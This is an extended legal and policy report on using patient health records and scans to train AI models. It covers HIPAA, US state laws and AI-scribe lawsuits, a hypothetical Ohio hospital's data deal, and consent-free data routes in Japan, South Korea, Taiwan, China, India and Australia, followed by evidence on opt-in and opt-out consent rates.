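Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on which organisation holds it. If a patient downloads her scan report and uploads it to a consumer app, HIPAA generally does not protect the app's copy. Sherman (2026), in *The US AI health data collision*, gives the example of a mental health app company that trains a predictive model on its customers' data. HIPAA restricts this training only if it covers the company.

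Many people now share such information with chatbots. According to Sherman, OpenAI said in January 2026 that about 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That month it also launched ChatGPT Health, a separate section where users can connect their medical records, and said it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models. In ordinary ChatGPT, it could train on consumers' conversations, including any medical reports they pasted in, unless they had switched this off.

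A company's promise not to train on health data has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers. But the company can usually change its terms for future data, and a user who agreed to training in the terms of service may have no grounds for complaint. If the Ohio hospital provides the same chatbot to its patients under a business associate agreement, HIPAA applies to what they type, though patients cannot easily tell from the screen whether it does.

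### State laws and the newer rules

HIPAA sets a minimum, and states can protect patients more strictly. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers much of the health data that HIPAA doesn't. Unless a company needs the data for a product the consumer asked for, it must get her consent to collect them and separate consent to share them. To sell them, it needs a signed authorization that expires after a year. Consumers can sue companies that violate the act.

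An app company that wants to train a new model on Washington users' symptoms would therefore find it hard to rely on its general terms of service. An argument that training is necessary for the service would be weak if the app already works without it. The act does not cover the Ohio hospital's scans, because it exempts information protected by HIPAA and patient data de-identified by HIPAA's methods.

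**California's** Confidentiality of Medical Information Act covers hospitals and many apps. It generally forbids providers to disclose medical information without authorization. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted this rule in a 2025 ruling in a case against Headway. The act's exceptions include one for genuine research. The act also treats some companies that offer health software to consumers as healthcare providers, so an app that HIPAA doesn't cover may have to follow much the same confidentiality rules as a clinic.

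California also restricts de-identified patient data. Since 2021, contracts to sell or license such data have had to bar the buyer from identifying patients and from passing the data to anyone who has not accepted the same terms. Since January 2026, a separate law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed any of it and whether it contains personal information. A patient might learn from this summary that a company uses medical records, but she would not learn whether hers are among them.

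The main new federal restriction is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025. It prohibits selling or licensing bulk health data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies linked to them. The threshold for bulk data is 10,000 Americans for ordinary health data and 100 for genomic data. The rule also covers de-identified records. Sherman reports that the team enforcing it has lost most of its staff, but hospitals that break the rule still face legal risk because the government has ten years to bring a case.

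President Trump's executive order of December 2025 aims to stop states from regulating AI in their own ways. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Sherman notes that many states are still passing AI rules. A developer that wants to operate nationally must still check the law in each patient's state.

### The lawsuits

Patients cannot sue a hospital directly for breaking HIPAA. They have to sue on other grounds, usually under state law, and in several recent suits they have alleged that AI note-taking is wiretapping.

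#### *Dinerstein v. Google*

In the best-known older case, the University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of adult patients' records so it could develop models to predict events such as readmission. The records were much like those in a limited data set, with no names but with dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. The agreement forbade Google to identify anyone and gave the university a perpetual licence to use the resulting models for its own research.

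Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by combining the records with its other data, such as phone locations. He also argued that the licence was payment, which would have made the disclosure a sale. The trial court took the second argument seriously but dismissed the case in 2020, partly because Dinerstein had not shown any financial loss.

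In July 2023, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Dinerstein did not allege that Google had identified him, so in the court's view he had not suffered the concrete harm that a federal lawsuit requires. The court therefore did not decide whether access to a finished model counts as payment for the records.

Hospitals should be careful about treating this ruling as approval of such deals. The ruling makes it hard for a patient to sue in federal court if nobody has identified her, but regulators do not need to show that a patient was harmed, and state courts have their own rules on who can sue. A recording of a patient's voice in an examination room also differs from a coded record because it identifies the patient directly.

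#### AI that records consultations

An "AI scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Many of the recent lawsuits concern Abridge's scribe. The patients usually object mainly to being recorded, but whether they have a case can depend on the vendor's right to train AI on the recording.

In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in state court in San Diego. He says he learned that he had been recorded only when he read his notes from a July appointment (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). He also claims in the suit that the records falsely stated that patients had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). If true, the false entries would be worse than missing forms, because they would mislead anyone who later checked the records for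 consent.

On 8 April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that an AI scribe sent confidential conversations to outside systems without informed consent. They sued under the Federal Wiretap Act and California laws, including those on wiretapping and medical confidentiality (Feldesman, *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform*, 2026). *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a similar case in Pennsylvania under that state's wiretapping law.

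The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio concerns training more directly. In November 2026, Van Alstin reported a parent's claim that Abridge used recordings of children's appointments to improve its products (*Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). She says that nobody told her family the scribe was on, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ohio generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation, such as the clinician, agrees, while California generally requires everyone to agree. What happened to the recordings afterwards may therefore matter more in Ohio than it does in California.

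None of these hospital cases appears to have produced a ruling on whether the recording or the training was lawful. The closest guidance comes from cases outside healthcare. In one, a customer who had ordered a pizza by phone sued ConverseNow, the company whose AI took the call. California's wiretapping law distinguishes between a tool that one party uses to record a conversation and an outsider who listens in. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the court asked whether ConverseNow was capable of using the recording for its own purposes, and let the case proceed.

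A similar approach would give hospitals a reason not to let vendors train on recordings. A vendor whose contract lets it improve its own models looks more like an outsider listening in. A clause that forbids reuse strengthens the defence that the scribe is only a recorder, but it doesn't excuse the hospital from asking patients before recording them.

Other judges have let similar claims proceed, at least in part. In November 2025, one refused to dismiss a suit against the call-centre company Invoca, according to a review by Holland & Knight (2026), which found that early rulings have gone both ways. In August 2026, another dismissed some claims against the meeting transcriber Otter.ai but allowed those about real-time interception and the collection of voice data (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). These rulings do not establish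 that the companies broke the law.

Patients may also struggle to find out what an AI scribe recorded. A Washington state judge ruled in 2026 that a patient had no right to the audio of her visit, treating it as administrative material similar to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other states. If other courts follow it, a vendor might be able to train AI on a recording that the patient has no right to hear.

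### A hospital's choice about one million scans

The Ohio hospital group can start by asking who will use the finished model. The Dublin company plans to sell its tumour detector around the world, so the hospital group should not treat the project as part of its own operations. Asking a million former patients for authorization would be slow and would miss those who have moved or died. A waiver of the authorization requirement is unlikely because the company does not need names. The remaining options are to share a limited data set or de-identified data.

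The company says it needs exact dates to find out which shadows turned out to be cancer. The hospital can match the scans to later diagnoses itself and label each scan "cancer confirmed within a year" or "no cancer found", so the company does not need the dates. De-identified data are therefore enough for the project, and they let the hospital accept payment or free use of the model without making an unlawful sale.

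The reports are the biggest problem. If 5% of them, or 50,000, contain a name or another identifier, and software finds 99% of these, it would miss 500. The hospital could not honestly claim to have removed everything on the list, so it should either use expert determination, with a manual check of a sample, or leave the reports out. Leaving the reports out is probably better, since the hospital can extract the size and position of each tumour into a simple table.

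Before signing, the hospital should read its existing contracts. The company that stores its scans may already have the right to de-identify and sell them, and an agreement with the Dublin buyer would not restrict those sales. The new agreement should name the permitted use and forbid identifying patients or reselling the data. Because the buyer is foreign and the dataset covers far more than 10,000 people, the Justice Department's rule also requires the hospital to prohibit the buyer from passing the data to the listed countries.

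The GDPR applies to the Dublin company's work even when the patients are American, because the company is established in the EU. The company therefore needs a legal basis for using the scans if they do not meet the European test for anonymous data.

HIPAA would let the hospital do all this without telling anyone. The hospital should still publish the company's name, the purpose of the project and what it will receive in return.

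## Obtaining data for AI training in Asia and Australia

The Dublin company now looks for chest X-rays in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China, India and Australia. Two of these countries would let it use coded or de-identified scans much as it could in Ohio. Taiwan bars commercial users from its insurance database. The table lists the main routes as of late 2026.

| Route | Must anyone ask the patient? | Who may use the data? | In what form? | Can she refuse? |
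|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, certified bodies | No, but the hospital must notify her | Research institutes and companies | Anonymised, or pseudonymised for certified users | Yes |
| Japan, amended general law (starts by July 2028) | No | Any organisation that meets the conditions | With names, if the project needs them | No opt-out |
| South Korea, pseudonymised data | No | Anyone doing scientific research, including companies | Pseudonymised | No |
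| South Korea, AI exception (starts 9 March 2027) | No | Organisations that already hold the data, with the regulator's approval | Identifiable | The regulator decides for her |
| Taiwan, insurance database | No | Public bodies, hospitals and universities | Pseudonymised | Yes |
| China | Yes, unless the data are anonymised or a narrow exception applies | Recipients named to the patient | Any form she agrees to | Yes, by withholding or withdrawing consent |
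| India, research exemption (starts May 2027) | No | The law sets no limit | The law sets no form | No |
| Australia, de-identified data | No | Anyone | De-identified | No |
| Australia, research exception | No, if an ethics committee agrees | Researchers with a approved project | Identifiable, if the project needs it | Only if the project offers it |

### Japan

Japan's general privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, requires a hospital to get a patient's consent before giving their data to another organisation. Article 27, reproduced in the Cabinet Office's *個人情報保護法の概要 及び いわゆる３年ごと見直しの検討状況* (2025), lists exceptions for purposes such as academic research and, when consent is hard to obtain, public health. Training a foreign company's tumour detector does not fit easily into either of these exceptions.

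The company could instead buy anonymised data, which several private firms already supply to drug companies and research institutions, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025*. It could also obtain data under Japan's Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, a special law in force since 2018. Patients deal only with the participating hospital, which notifies them and sends their records to a government-certified body unless they object. That body anonymises the records and supplies them to researchers and companies, as Law.asia's *Japan is easing restrictions on medical data under two key laws* explains.

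Anonymising records this thoroughly can remove the rare values that make them useful. Since April 2024, the certified bodies have therefore also been able to supply pseudonymised data, but only to users that are also certified. In March 2025, AstraZeneca became the first company to be certified as a user (Pharma Japan's *AZ Wins Certification to Allow Use of Pseudonymized Medical Info* (2025)).

#### The exception for "statistical creation"

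The general law will soon be looser than this special scheme. On 10 July 2026, parliament passed an amendment that will let organisations supply personal data without consent for "statistical creation", which includes training AI. The government has yet to set a start date, but the exception will take effect no later than mid-July 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026).

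The lawyer Watanabe (2026) sets out the conditions for the exception in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*. The recipient may use the data only for statistical creation and generally may not pass it on. The recipient and the hospital must publish their names and a description of the work, and sign an agreement that cites the exception. The output must not be information about individuals, so a general model can qualify but a score for each patient cannot. A tumour detector should qualify, since training it produces no findings about the people in the training set. However, Watanabe advises caution with models that estimate a person's health risk, and the regulator still has to write the detailed rules.

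The government confirmed in parliament that the exception covers medical histories with names attached. Opposition members of the upper house tried to exclude sensitive data but lost the vote. Ministers also declined to make hospitals remove names from every record first, because this would be a heavy burden where the data are free text. But a hospital would break the law if it carelessly left in names that the project plainly did not need and that it could easily remove. The conditions do not include an opt-out, so a patient who reads about the project on the hospital's website may have no simple way to keep her X-ray out of it.

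Critics in parliament complained that the general law would now be more permissive than the special law for medical data. The government replied that the two laws have different aims, and that requiring certificates would discourage the uses it wants to promote. This reply describes the policy fairly, but it doesn't explain why a company would still go to a certified body, unless it needs records the body has linked across hospitals.

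Medical secrecy may limit the exception in practice. The health ministry told parliament that a doctor who supplies records under the exception could still breach confidentiality. Meeting the exception's conditions would count in the doctor's favour, but each disclosure would have to be reasonable in its circumstances. The upper house asked for medical guidelines on this point, and a cautious hospital will probably wait for them. If a company misuses the data of more than 1,000 people, the regulator will also be able to confiscate the proceeds, and a hospital that accepted the company's stated plans without checking them may have to give up what it earned too.

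The amendment is stricter than American law about what contractors may do with hospital records. They may use the records only as far as the contracted task requires, and Watanabe counts training a general-purpose model for other customers as a breach. A firm that stores a Japanese hospital's scans therefore could not acquire them as training data through a clause in its software contract, as a firm in Ohio can.

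The reform also helps hospitals that do their own research, because the amended law states that hospitals can count as academic research institutions. Ochiai (2026) says in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* that this resolves a long-standing question. A company cannot use the academic research exception to develop a product in a hospital's name. Japan is also discussing its own counterpart to the EHDS, and the discussions had reached an interim outline by February 2026, according to Itakura (2026) in *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状*.

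### South Korea

South Korea lets companies train AI on pseudonymised (coded) patient records without consent. A 2020 revision of its Personal Information Protection Act allows organisations to use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and record-keeping in the public interest. Min contrasts this with Europe in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*. Pseudonymisation is itself a condition that makes the use lawful in South Korea, whereas in Europe it is a safeguard and the company still needs a separate legal basis.

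The act defines scientific research by its methods rather than by who carries it out, and expressly includes technological development and privately funded work. When the health ministry issued guidelines for medical data in 2020, one of its officials gave drug and device development as examples, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Consent Required for Mental Illness and Genomic Information*. The guidelines still required consent for genomic data and data on mental illness, but would not have required it for the Dublin company's X-rays.

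Data holders have not always agreed on what this definition covers. In 2021 the public agency that reviews insurance claims approved access to pseudonymised data for several private insurers, but the national insurer rejected similar applications. Private insurers can do research that meets the legal definition, but they also have an interest in learning which customers cost more.

The Medical Services Act strictly limits outsiders' access to identifiable patient records and takes precedence over the privacy act. Once a hospital has pseudonymised the records, the privacy act governs them instead, according to the Korean chapter of Chambers. The Bioethics and Safety Act requires ethics approval and written consent for research on human subjects. *Clarifying Guidelines for the Use of Medical Data for Research* (2024) describes uncertainty about whether the bioethics act or the privacy act applies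 to a study of pseudonymised records, so a hospital's ethics board could ask for more than the privacy act does.

In March 2026 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, made the coded route easier to use. It cut the required forms from 24 to 10 and allowed organisations to name related future purposes in advance, so they don't have to repeat the review for each one. It also relaxed the limits on how long they can process the data, to suit continuous AI training (Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted revised guidelines on processing of pseudonymised information*).

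South Korean patients have almost no way to refuse. Once an organisation has pseudonymised their data, the act removes their rights to see it, correct it or stop its use. Some people demanded that the phone company SK Telecom not pseudonymise their data. Lower courts agreed with them, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court held that the right to stop processing did not cover pseudonymisation.

#### Training on original records

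On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly went further and passed an exception for AI development that covers personal data in their original form. It takes effect on 9 March 2027 (*Segye Ilbo*'s *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026)). *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (Min, 2026) lists the conditions in the bill as it stood shortly before the final vote. Anonymised or pseudonymised data must be insufficient for the project, and safeguards must be in place. The project must also have a public or social benefit or protect people, and the risk of unfairly infringing their rights must be markedly low. The commission decides each case.

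A draft decree of 23 November 2026 would require a developer to appoint a responsible person and delete the data once it no longer needed them. High-risk projects would also need a prior risk assessment and strict access controls, as *Segye Ilbo* reported the next day.

The exception will probably change little for chest X-rays. A company can train a tumour detector on coded images, so it would fail the first condition. The exception is also limited to organisations that already hold data lawfully, and it amends only the privacy act, so the Medical Services Act still restricts what a hospital may show to outsiders. The exception matters more for recordings whose value lies in faces or voices. Kwon (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, describes a trial that the government authorised in May 2026 under a separate scheme for testing new products. Its operators film trauma rooms, where many patients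 arrive unconscious, and ask the patients for consent afterwards. They must also de-identify the data. Kwon points out that these patients did not apply to take part in an experiment.

Min objects that the exception moves the decision from the organisation to the regulator without settling who supervises the regulator. That is a weakness if the commission approves projects in private. Still, an outside body will examine each project before it uses original records, which Japan's new exception does not require.

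### Taiwan

Taiwan's National Health Insurance is compulsory and covers nearly everyone, so its database records almost all the care residents receive. For years the insurer supplied these data to research databases without asking patients for consent. In 2012 a group of citizens, supported by a human rights association, asked the insurer to stop sharing their data. It refused, and they lost in the administrative courts before taking their case to the Constitutional Court.

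On 12 August 2022, the court upheld the provision of Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act that allows public bodies and academic institutions to use health data for research without consent, if the data no longer identify anyone. It reasoned that privacy does not entitle patients to veto every important public use of their data in advance. But it found three gaps in the law unconstitutional: Taiwan had no independent supervisor for personal data, no statute set out how the insurer could store, process and share the data, and people had no right to make the insurer stop reusing their data for another purpose.

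In its third finding, the court accepted that the legislature could dispense with consent at the start, but not that it could also deny people control afterwards. The court let the legislature define exceptions to the right to refuse and set a three-year deadline, after which people could demand an end to the reuse of their data even if the legislature had not passed a new statute.

The legislature missed that deadline by almost four months, passing the National Health Insurance Data Management Act on 2 December 2025. The act came into force on 10 August 2026. ETTV America's *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026) summarises its rules. Only government bodies, domestic medical institutions, universities and commissioned academic organisations can apply for data, and only for a public purpose such as better care, public health or academic research. The insurer must pseudonymise the data first, and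 published results must not identify anyone.

People in Taiwan can apply to the national health insurer at any time to stop the reuse of their data, and the insurer must record their refusal within 30 days. They need to deal with only one organisation because that insurer holds the whole database. Unapproved use carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. The longest prison sentence, ten years, is for attacks on the database meant to endanger national security or social stability (SETN's *健保新法上路！「最高罰1000萬」 這情況最重關10年*).

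The act bans commercial use, so the Dublin company cannot apply. But it also requires that a share of any industrial benefits a study yields within 15 years go back to the insurance fund, so the legislature evidently expected some approved research to lead to products. A Taiwanese hospital might train a model for academic purposes and later license it to a company, with part of the income returning through the fund to the people whose records were used. Cases will be harder to decide when a company is already waiting for the model at the time the hospital applies.

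The act governs the insurer's data. If the company wanted X-rays from a hospital's own archive, the Personal Data Protection Act would apply instead. Its research provision is open to academic institutions and public bodies but not to companies, so the company would generally need written consent or anonymised images.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats medical data as sensitive. An organisation that relies on consent to use such data must obtain "separate consent", meaning that the patient agrees to that use specifically rather than as part of general terms. A hospital that wants to give patients' X-rays to a company must also tell the patients who the company is and what it will do with the X-rays, and get separate consent to the transfer. Patients can withdraw their consent.

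The law permits some uses without consent, for example when an organisation needs the data to perform a legal duty or respond to a public health emergency. It has no general exception for scientific research and no equivalent of Europe's "legitimate interests" basis for using data. On paper, a company that wants identifiable X-rays for a commercial model therefore needs the patients' consent.

Hospitals have several ways to avoid asking each patient again. The simplest is to anonymise the data, because the law does not cover information that cannot identify anyone and cannot be restored to a form that does. Coded data do not meet this standard. Some hospitals also include research in the forms patients sign on admission, although a broad clause about future research is hard to reconcile with consent to a specific use.

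Others rely on research practice. A recommended national standard from 2020 allows researchers to use partly de-identified "limited data sets", which closely resemble the American limited data set, without the patient's authorisation. But the standard predates the privacy law and cannot create an exception to it. Rules on medical research from 2023 exempt some studies of anonymised data from ethics review, but not if they involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The company's project would therefore need ethics review, and approval would not replace the consent that the privacy law requires.

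Sending sensitive data on 10,000 or more people out of China within a year generally requires a security assessment by the national internet regulator. The rules on human genetic resources are stricter still for foreign organisations, but they do not cover medical images. The Dublin company would find it easier to have a Chinese partner train the model inside the hospital and export only the model, provided the model itself contains no personal data.

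### India

Most of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 does not yet apply. The government issued the Act's rules in November 2025, and its main duties start in May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 require companies, including private hospital chains, to get written consent before they collect medical records and permission before they disclose them. The 2011 rules do not generally bind government hospitals.

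India's new act requires consent to use personal data, except for a list of uses that includes medical emergencies and certain public services but not commercial product development. It defines consent much as the GDPR does. The act has no separate category of sensitive data, so a chest X-ray gets the same protection as a shopping history. Licensed consent managers will let people give and withdraw consent through one service, but they help only where the act requires consent.

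The act does not apply to personal data that an organisation needs for research, archiving or statistics, if the organisation does not use the data to make decisions about specific people and follows prescribed standards. These standards, set out in the rules, include using only the data it needs, keeping them secure and retaining them no longer than necessary. They do not require the organisation to notify patients, offer an opt-out or pseudonymise the data.

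Neither the act nor the rules define research or limit it to universities. The Dublin company could argue that developing a tumour detector is research and that training it involves no decision about anyone whose X-ray is used. The wording makes this argument plausible, but the law is written around consent, and a court might not accept that a company can go without it whenever it describes product development as research. The exemption would cover the hospital only as far as its disclosure was necessary for the research.

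The guidelines of the Indian Council of Medical Research, the national research body, cover some of what the act leaves out. They require an ethics committee to review studies of patient data. The committee can waive consent when the risk is minimal, for example in a study of old records without names. A hospital that supplies X-rays under the exemption should still consult its committee, because nobody else is likely to ask whether the patients would object.

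### Australia

Australia's Privacy Act generally lets an organisation use health information only for the purpose it was collected for, or for a directly related purpose that the patient would reasonably expect. Any other use requires the patient's consent or an exception. A research exception lets private hospitals and clinics disclose identifiable records if the research is relevant to public health or safety and asking patients for consent is impracticable.

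The project must also follow guidelines approved under section 95A of the act. These require a human research ethics committee to decide whether the public interest in the research substantially outweighs the public interest in privacy. The national statement on research ethics sets further conditions for waiving consent, including that there is no known or likely reason to think that the patients would have refused. This condition can be difficult for a company that plans to sell the result, because it makes evidence of patients' actual views relevant.

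The Privacy Act does not apply to de-identified data, so the Dublin company needs neither consent nor a waiver to use them. Australia's largest case of this kind involved the same product the company wants to build.

#### I-MED and Harrison.ai

I-MED is Australia's largest medical imaging company, with 250 clinics that carry out more than six million procedures a year. It formed a joint venture, Annalise.ai, with the AI company Harrison.ai to develop software that helps radiologists read scans. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave the venture just under 30 million patient studies, each of which can contain several images from one session, and a similar number of reports. The figures come from *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator.

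I-MED did not notify the patients or ask for their consent, and they learned of the arrangement from the press in September 2024. I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with research bodies "as authorised by Australian law", but the University of Wollongong's *An imaging company gave its patients X-rays and CT scans* points out that few Australians read and understand such policies. The article also notes reports that angry patients were avoiding I-MED. The attorney-general and the Greens voiced concern, and the regulator began inquiries (InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*).

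I-MED argued that it did not need to notify anyone because it had de-identified the data. It had separated the records from its main database and scanned them with text recognition software. It replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with codes produced by hashing, a calculation meant to be hard to reverse. It shifted dates randomly within a set number of years and grouped unusual values into larger categories. It blacked out any text within the outer 10% of an image. The contract prohibited Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or disclosing the data, and required it to keep the data in a secure environment.

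The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, accepted this argument on 31 July 2025 and closed the inquiries. She found that the risk of identification was low enough for the data to fall outside the Privacy Act. De-identification had failed in a very small number of cases. Annalise.ai reported these to I-MED, and the companies then deleted or de-identified the material. The report presents the case as an example of good privacy practice, but states that this is not an endorsement of I-MED and that the commissioner could still open an investigation.

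The finding rests on less evidence than the headlines suggested, because the regulator made only preliminary inquiries and its staff reviewed samples that the companies supplied. Their published account covers names, dates and text on the images. It does not mention testing whether software could match the X-rays themselves to other images of the same patient, which Packhäuser and colleagues had shown to be possible. The Australian test is whether identification is practical in the circumstances, and the contract and secure storage made it much less practical. The same files might well have failed the test if they had been on an open website.

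The regulator also did not have to decide whether I-MED should have told its patients, because the duty to notify, like the other duties, no longer applied once the data were no longer personal. I-MED could have put a notice in its clinics at little cost and offered an opt-out before it removed the names. The ruling does not prevent other imaging companies from doing this, and those that did would be less likely to lose patients if a journalist reported how the data were used.

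### The law and the organisation of care

Taiwan and South Korea each have a single compulsory health insurer, so either country could record a patient's refusal once and apply it to the whole insurance database. Taiwan does so because its Constitutional Court required a right to refuse, but South Korea's privacy act removes that right once the data are coded. The two countries also differ on companies' access, as South Korean law counts privately funded work as research while Taiwan's act bans commercial use. These differences come from law, since the two countries organise insurance so similarly.

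A single insurer makes it easier to challenge the system as well as to run an opt-out. The Taiwanese citizens could send their opt-out requests to one body and sue it when it rejected them. An Australian whose scans are spread across private clinics and public hospitals would first have to find out which of them had supplied scans to a developer.

But insurance data are mainly useful for studying diagnoses, treatments and costs. A company that wants X-rays has to get them from hospitals and clinics, so it matters more who owns those. In Australia, the private chain I-MED could decide on its own to supply millions of imaging studies, and the Privacy Act allowed it to share de-identified scans without telling patients. Public hospitals belong to the states, several of which have their own health privacy laws, so a company seeking as many scans from them would probably have to deal with several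 governments and ethics committees.

Japan has many insurers and mostly private hospitals, which helps explain why it created certified bodies to gather records from them. The amended general law will allow companies to approach hospitals directly, but it won't make the hospitals' records compatible or require any hospital to take part. A company that needs one patient's history from several hospitals may still find the certified bodies worth paying for.

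In China, public hospitals provide most hospital care, so government policy can open or close access to health records on a large scale. Since March 2025, trial rules have let governments authorise selected companies to develop products from public data, which can include data from public hospitals. A hospital may refuse to deal with a company outside such a scheme, even if every patient has consented.

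Private providers, many of them small, deliver much of India's healthcare, and plenty still keep paper records. The country's new data protection act covers only digital data, including digitised paper records. Its generous research exemption is therefore most useful to the large urban hospitals that already have digital archives. A model trained on their data could work poorly for rural patients whose records were unavailable.

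## Choosing between opt-in and opt-out

A hospital that may lawfully share records without consent can still ask patients first (opt-in) or let them refuse (opt-out). Opt-in gives patients more control but gives researchers fewer records than opt-out. How many fewer depends heavily on how the hospital asks. Which patients are missing also matters, because they are rarely a random sample.

### Consent rates among people who were asked

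The main evidence is *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 15 studies of consent to reuse routine health records for research. Thirteen studies used opt-in, one used opt-out, and one used both. In the 13 opt-in studies, 84% of the 72,418 people approached agreed. In the opt-out study, 96.8% of 2,463 patients did not opt out.

The average consent rate of 84% makes opt-in look more successful than it is. Rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%, and two large American studies supplied about two-thirds of the people. One asked parents at the end of a telephone interview about their children's vaccinations, and the other asked patients as they registered at a hospital, so both groups were already dealing with someone when they were asked. The consent rate for requests by post was only 56.5%. Rates were higher for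 broad consent than for consent to a single study (90.1% against 79.2%), but the setting may explain much of that gap, because researchers who sought broad consent mostly asked at the hospital or at the start of treatment, while most of the others wrote letters.

The opt-out study is also unusual. Researchers in Minnesota wrote to patients asking for a yes or no, and state law let them count silence as agreement. More than 80% replied. Most opt-outs instead rely on a notice that patients may never see, so fewer people would probably refuse under them.

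Only one study in the review compared the two procedures on similar people. In South Australia, Berry and colleagues randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive an opt-in or an opt-out letter about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Only 21% of the mothers agreed under the opt-in, while 95.6% stayed in under the opt-out. About three-quarters of the mothers therefore seem to have gone along with whichever default they were given.

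Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, studied Radboud, a Dutch university hospital that began asking all new patients for consent in January 2020. Patients could answer online, and reception staff were supposed to ask those who had not. Of the 101,437 patients approached by June 2023, 65.3% agreed, 7.9% refused and 26.8% gave no answer. Under the hospital's earlier opt-out system, fewer than 1% had refused. But an internal check had found that about nine in ten patients did not know their data was used for research, which means few patients can have decided to stay in.

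Early in the project, the hospital tried to telephone 700 patients who had not answered the consent question. It got a decision from 363 of them, and 316 agreed. Many had missed the question or thought they had already answered it. People who pick up the phone may be more willing to agree than those who don't, but an opt-in excludes many patients who have no objection.

*High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (Richter, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports that 390 outpatients at a rheumatology clinic in Germany were offered a broad consent form and 74.9% signed it. The form allowed analysis by AI and sharing with companies. None of the patients who declined had read it, and they gave reasons such as lack of time. Two earlier German studies, cited in *Ethical, Legal, and Practical Concerns Surrounding the Implemention of New Forms*, found acceptance rates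 of 58.9% and 86.9%.

### People whom nobody asked

A consent rate covers only the patients who were asked, and they may be a small share of a hospital's patients. Radboud holds more than 2.3 million patient files and did not go back to existing patients to ask for consent. It also left out emergency patients, children under 16 and people unable to decide for themselves. If it could use only the records of patients who said yes, it would have less than 3% of its files.

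*REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) covers a year in which Geneva's university hospitals saw about 190,000 patients. The hospitals posted a consent form to the 44,819 who had been inpatients and had a Swiss address, and 10,299 signed. *Information Mode–Dependent Success Rates of Obtaining German Medical Informatics Initiative–Compliant Broad Consent* (Hans, Kleinekort and colleagues, 2024) reports on a sample of 419 patients at an emergency department in Freiburg. The researchers ruled out 110 for reasons such as age, language or confusion, and could not reach another 157 to check their eligibility. Of the 151 who remained, 68 consented.

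| Hospital | Agreed, among those who gave a decision | Agreed, among those approached or eligible | Agreed, among the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud | 89% | 65% | Under 3% of all files |
| Geneva | 79% | 23% | About 5% of patients seen that year |
| Freiburg | 74% | 45% | 16% of the emergency patients sampled |

All three columns are accurate, but a company planning a dataset needs the last one. The gap can be even wider in general practice. *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) reports 473 broad consents among the 112,799 patients of a German practice network, or 0.4%. The practices did not record how many patients they had asked, so it is unclear how much of this is due to refusal.

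The participation rate in an opt-out system, by contrast, includes people who never heard of the choice. A rate of 99% may mean that patients are content to share their records or that the leaflet explaining how to opt out was hard to find.

### Who agrees

In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, people who agreed tended to have more education, higher incomes and better health than those who did not. These findings are uncertain because only seven studies compared the two groups with adequate statistics, and their results often conflicted. De Man and colleagues also conclude that men were more likely to agree, but they base this on one of the four opt-in studies that tested it, and Radboud found no notable difference between men and women.

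The two opt-out studies found fewer differences, but they had little chance of finding any. The Australian trial had only 25 objectors, too few to say much about their education or income. It also did not test whether the opt-in distorted the sample more than the opt-out. The case that opt-outs produce more representative data therefore depends partly on the arithmetic point that if almost everyone stays in, those who leave cannot change the average much.

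Even the direction of the bias varies. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, 13% of the women who had not consented had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had consented. Some of those who had not consented may never have been offered the form. In Geneva, 7.6% of the people who signed had cancer, compared with 4.2% of those who did not reply. In the German general practice, 62.0% of the patients who signed had more than two chronic conditions, compared with 36.1% of the others. The patients who signed also visited more often, which gave staff more chances to ask them.

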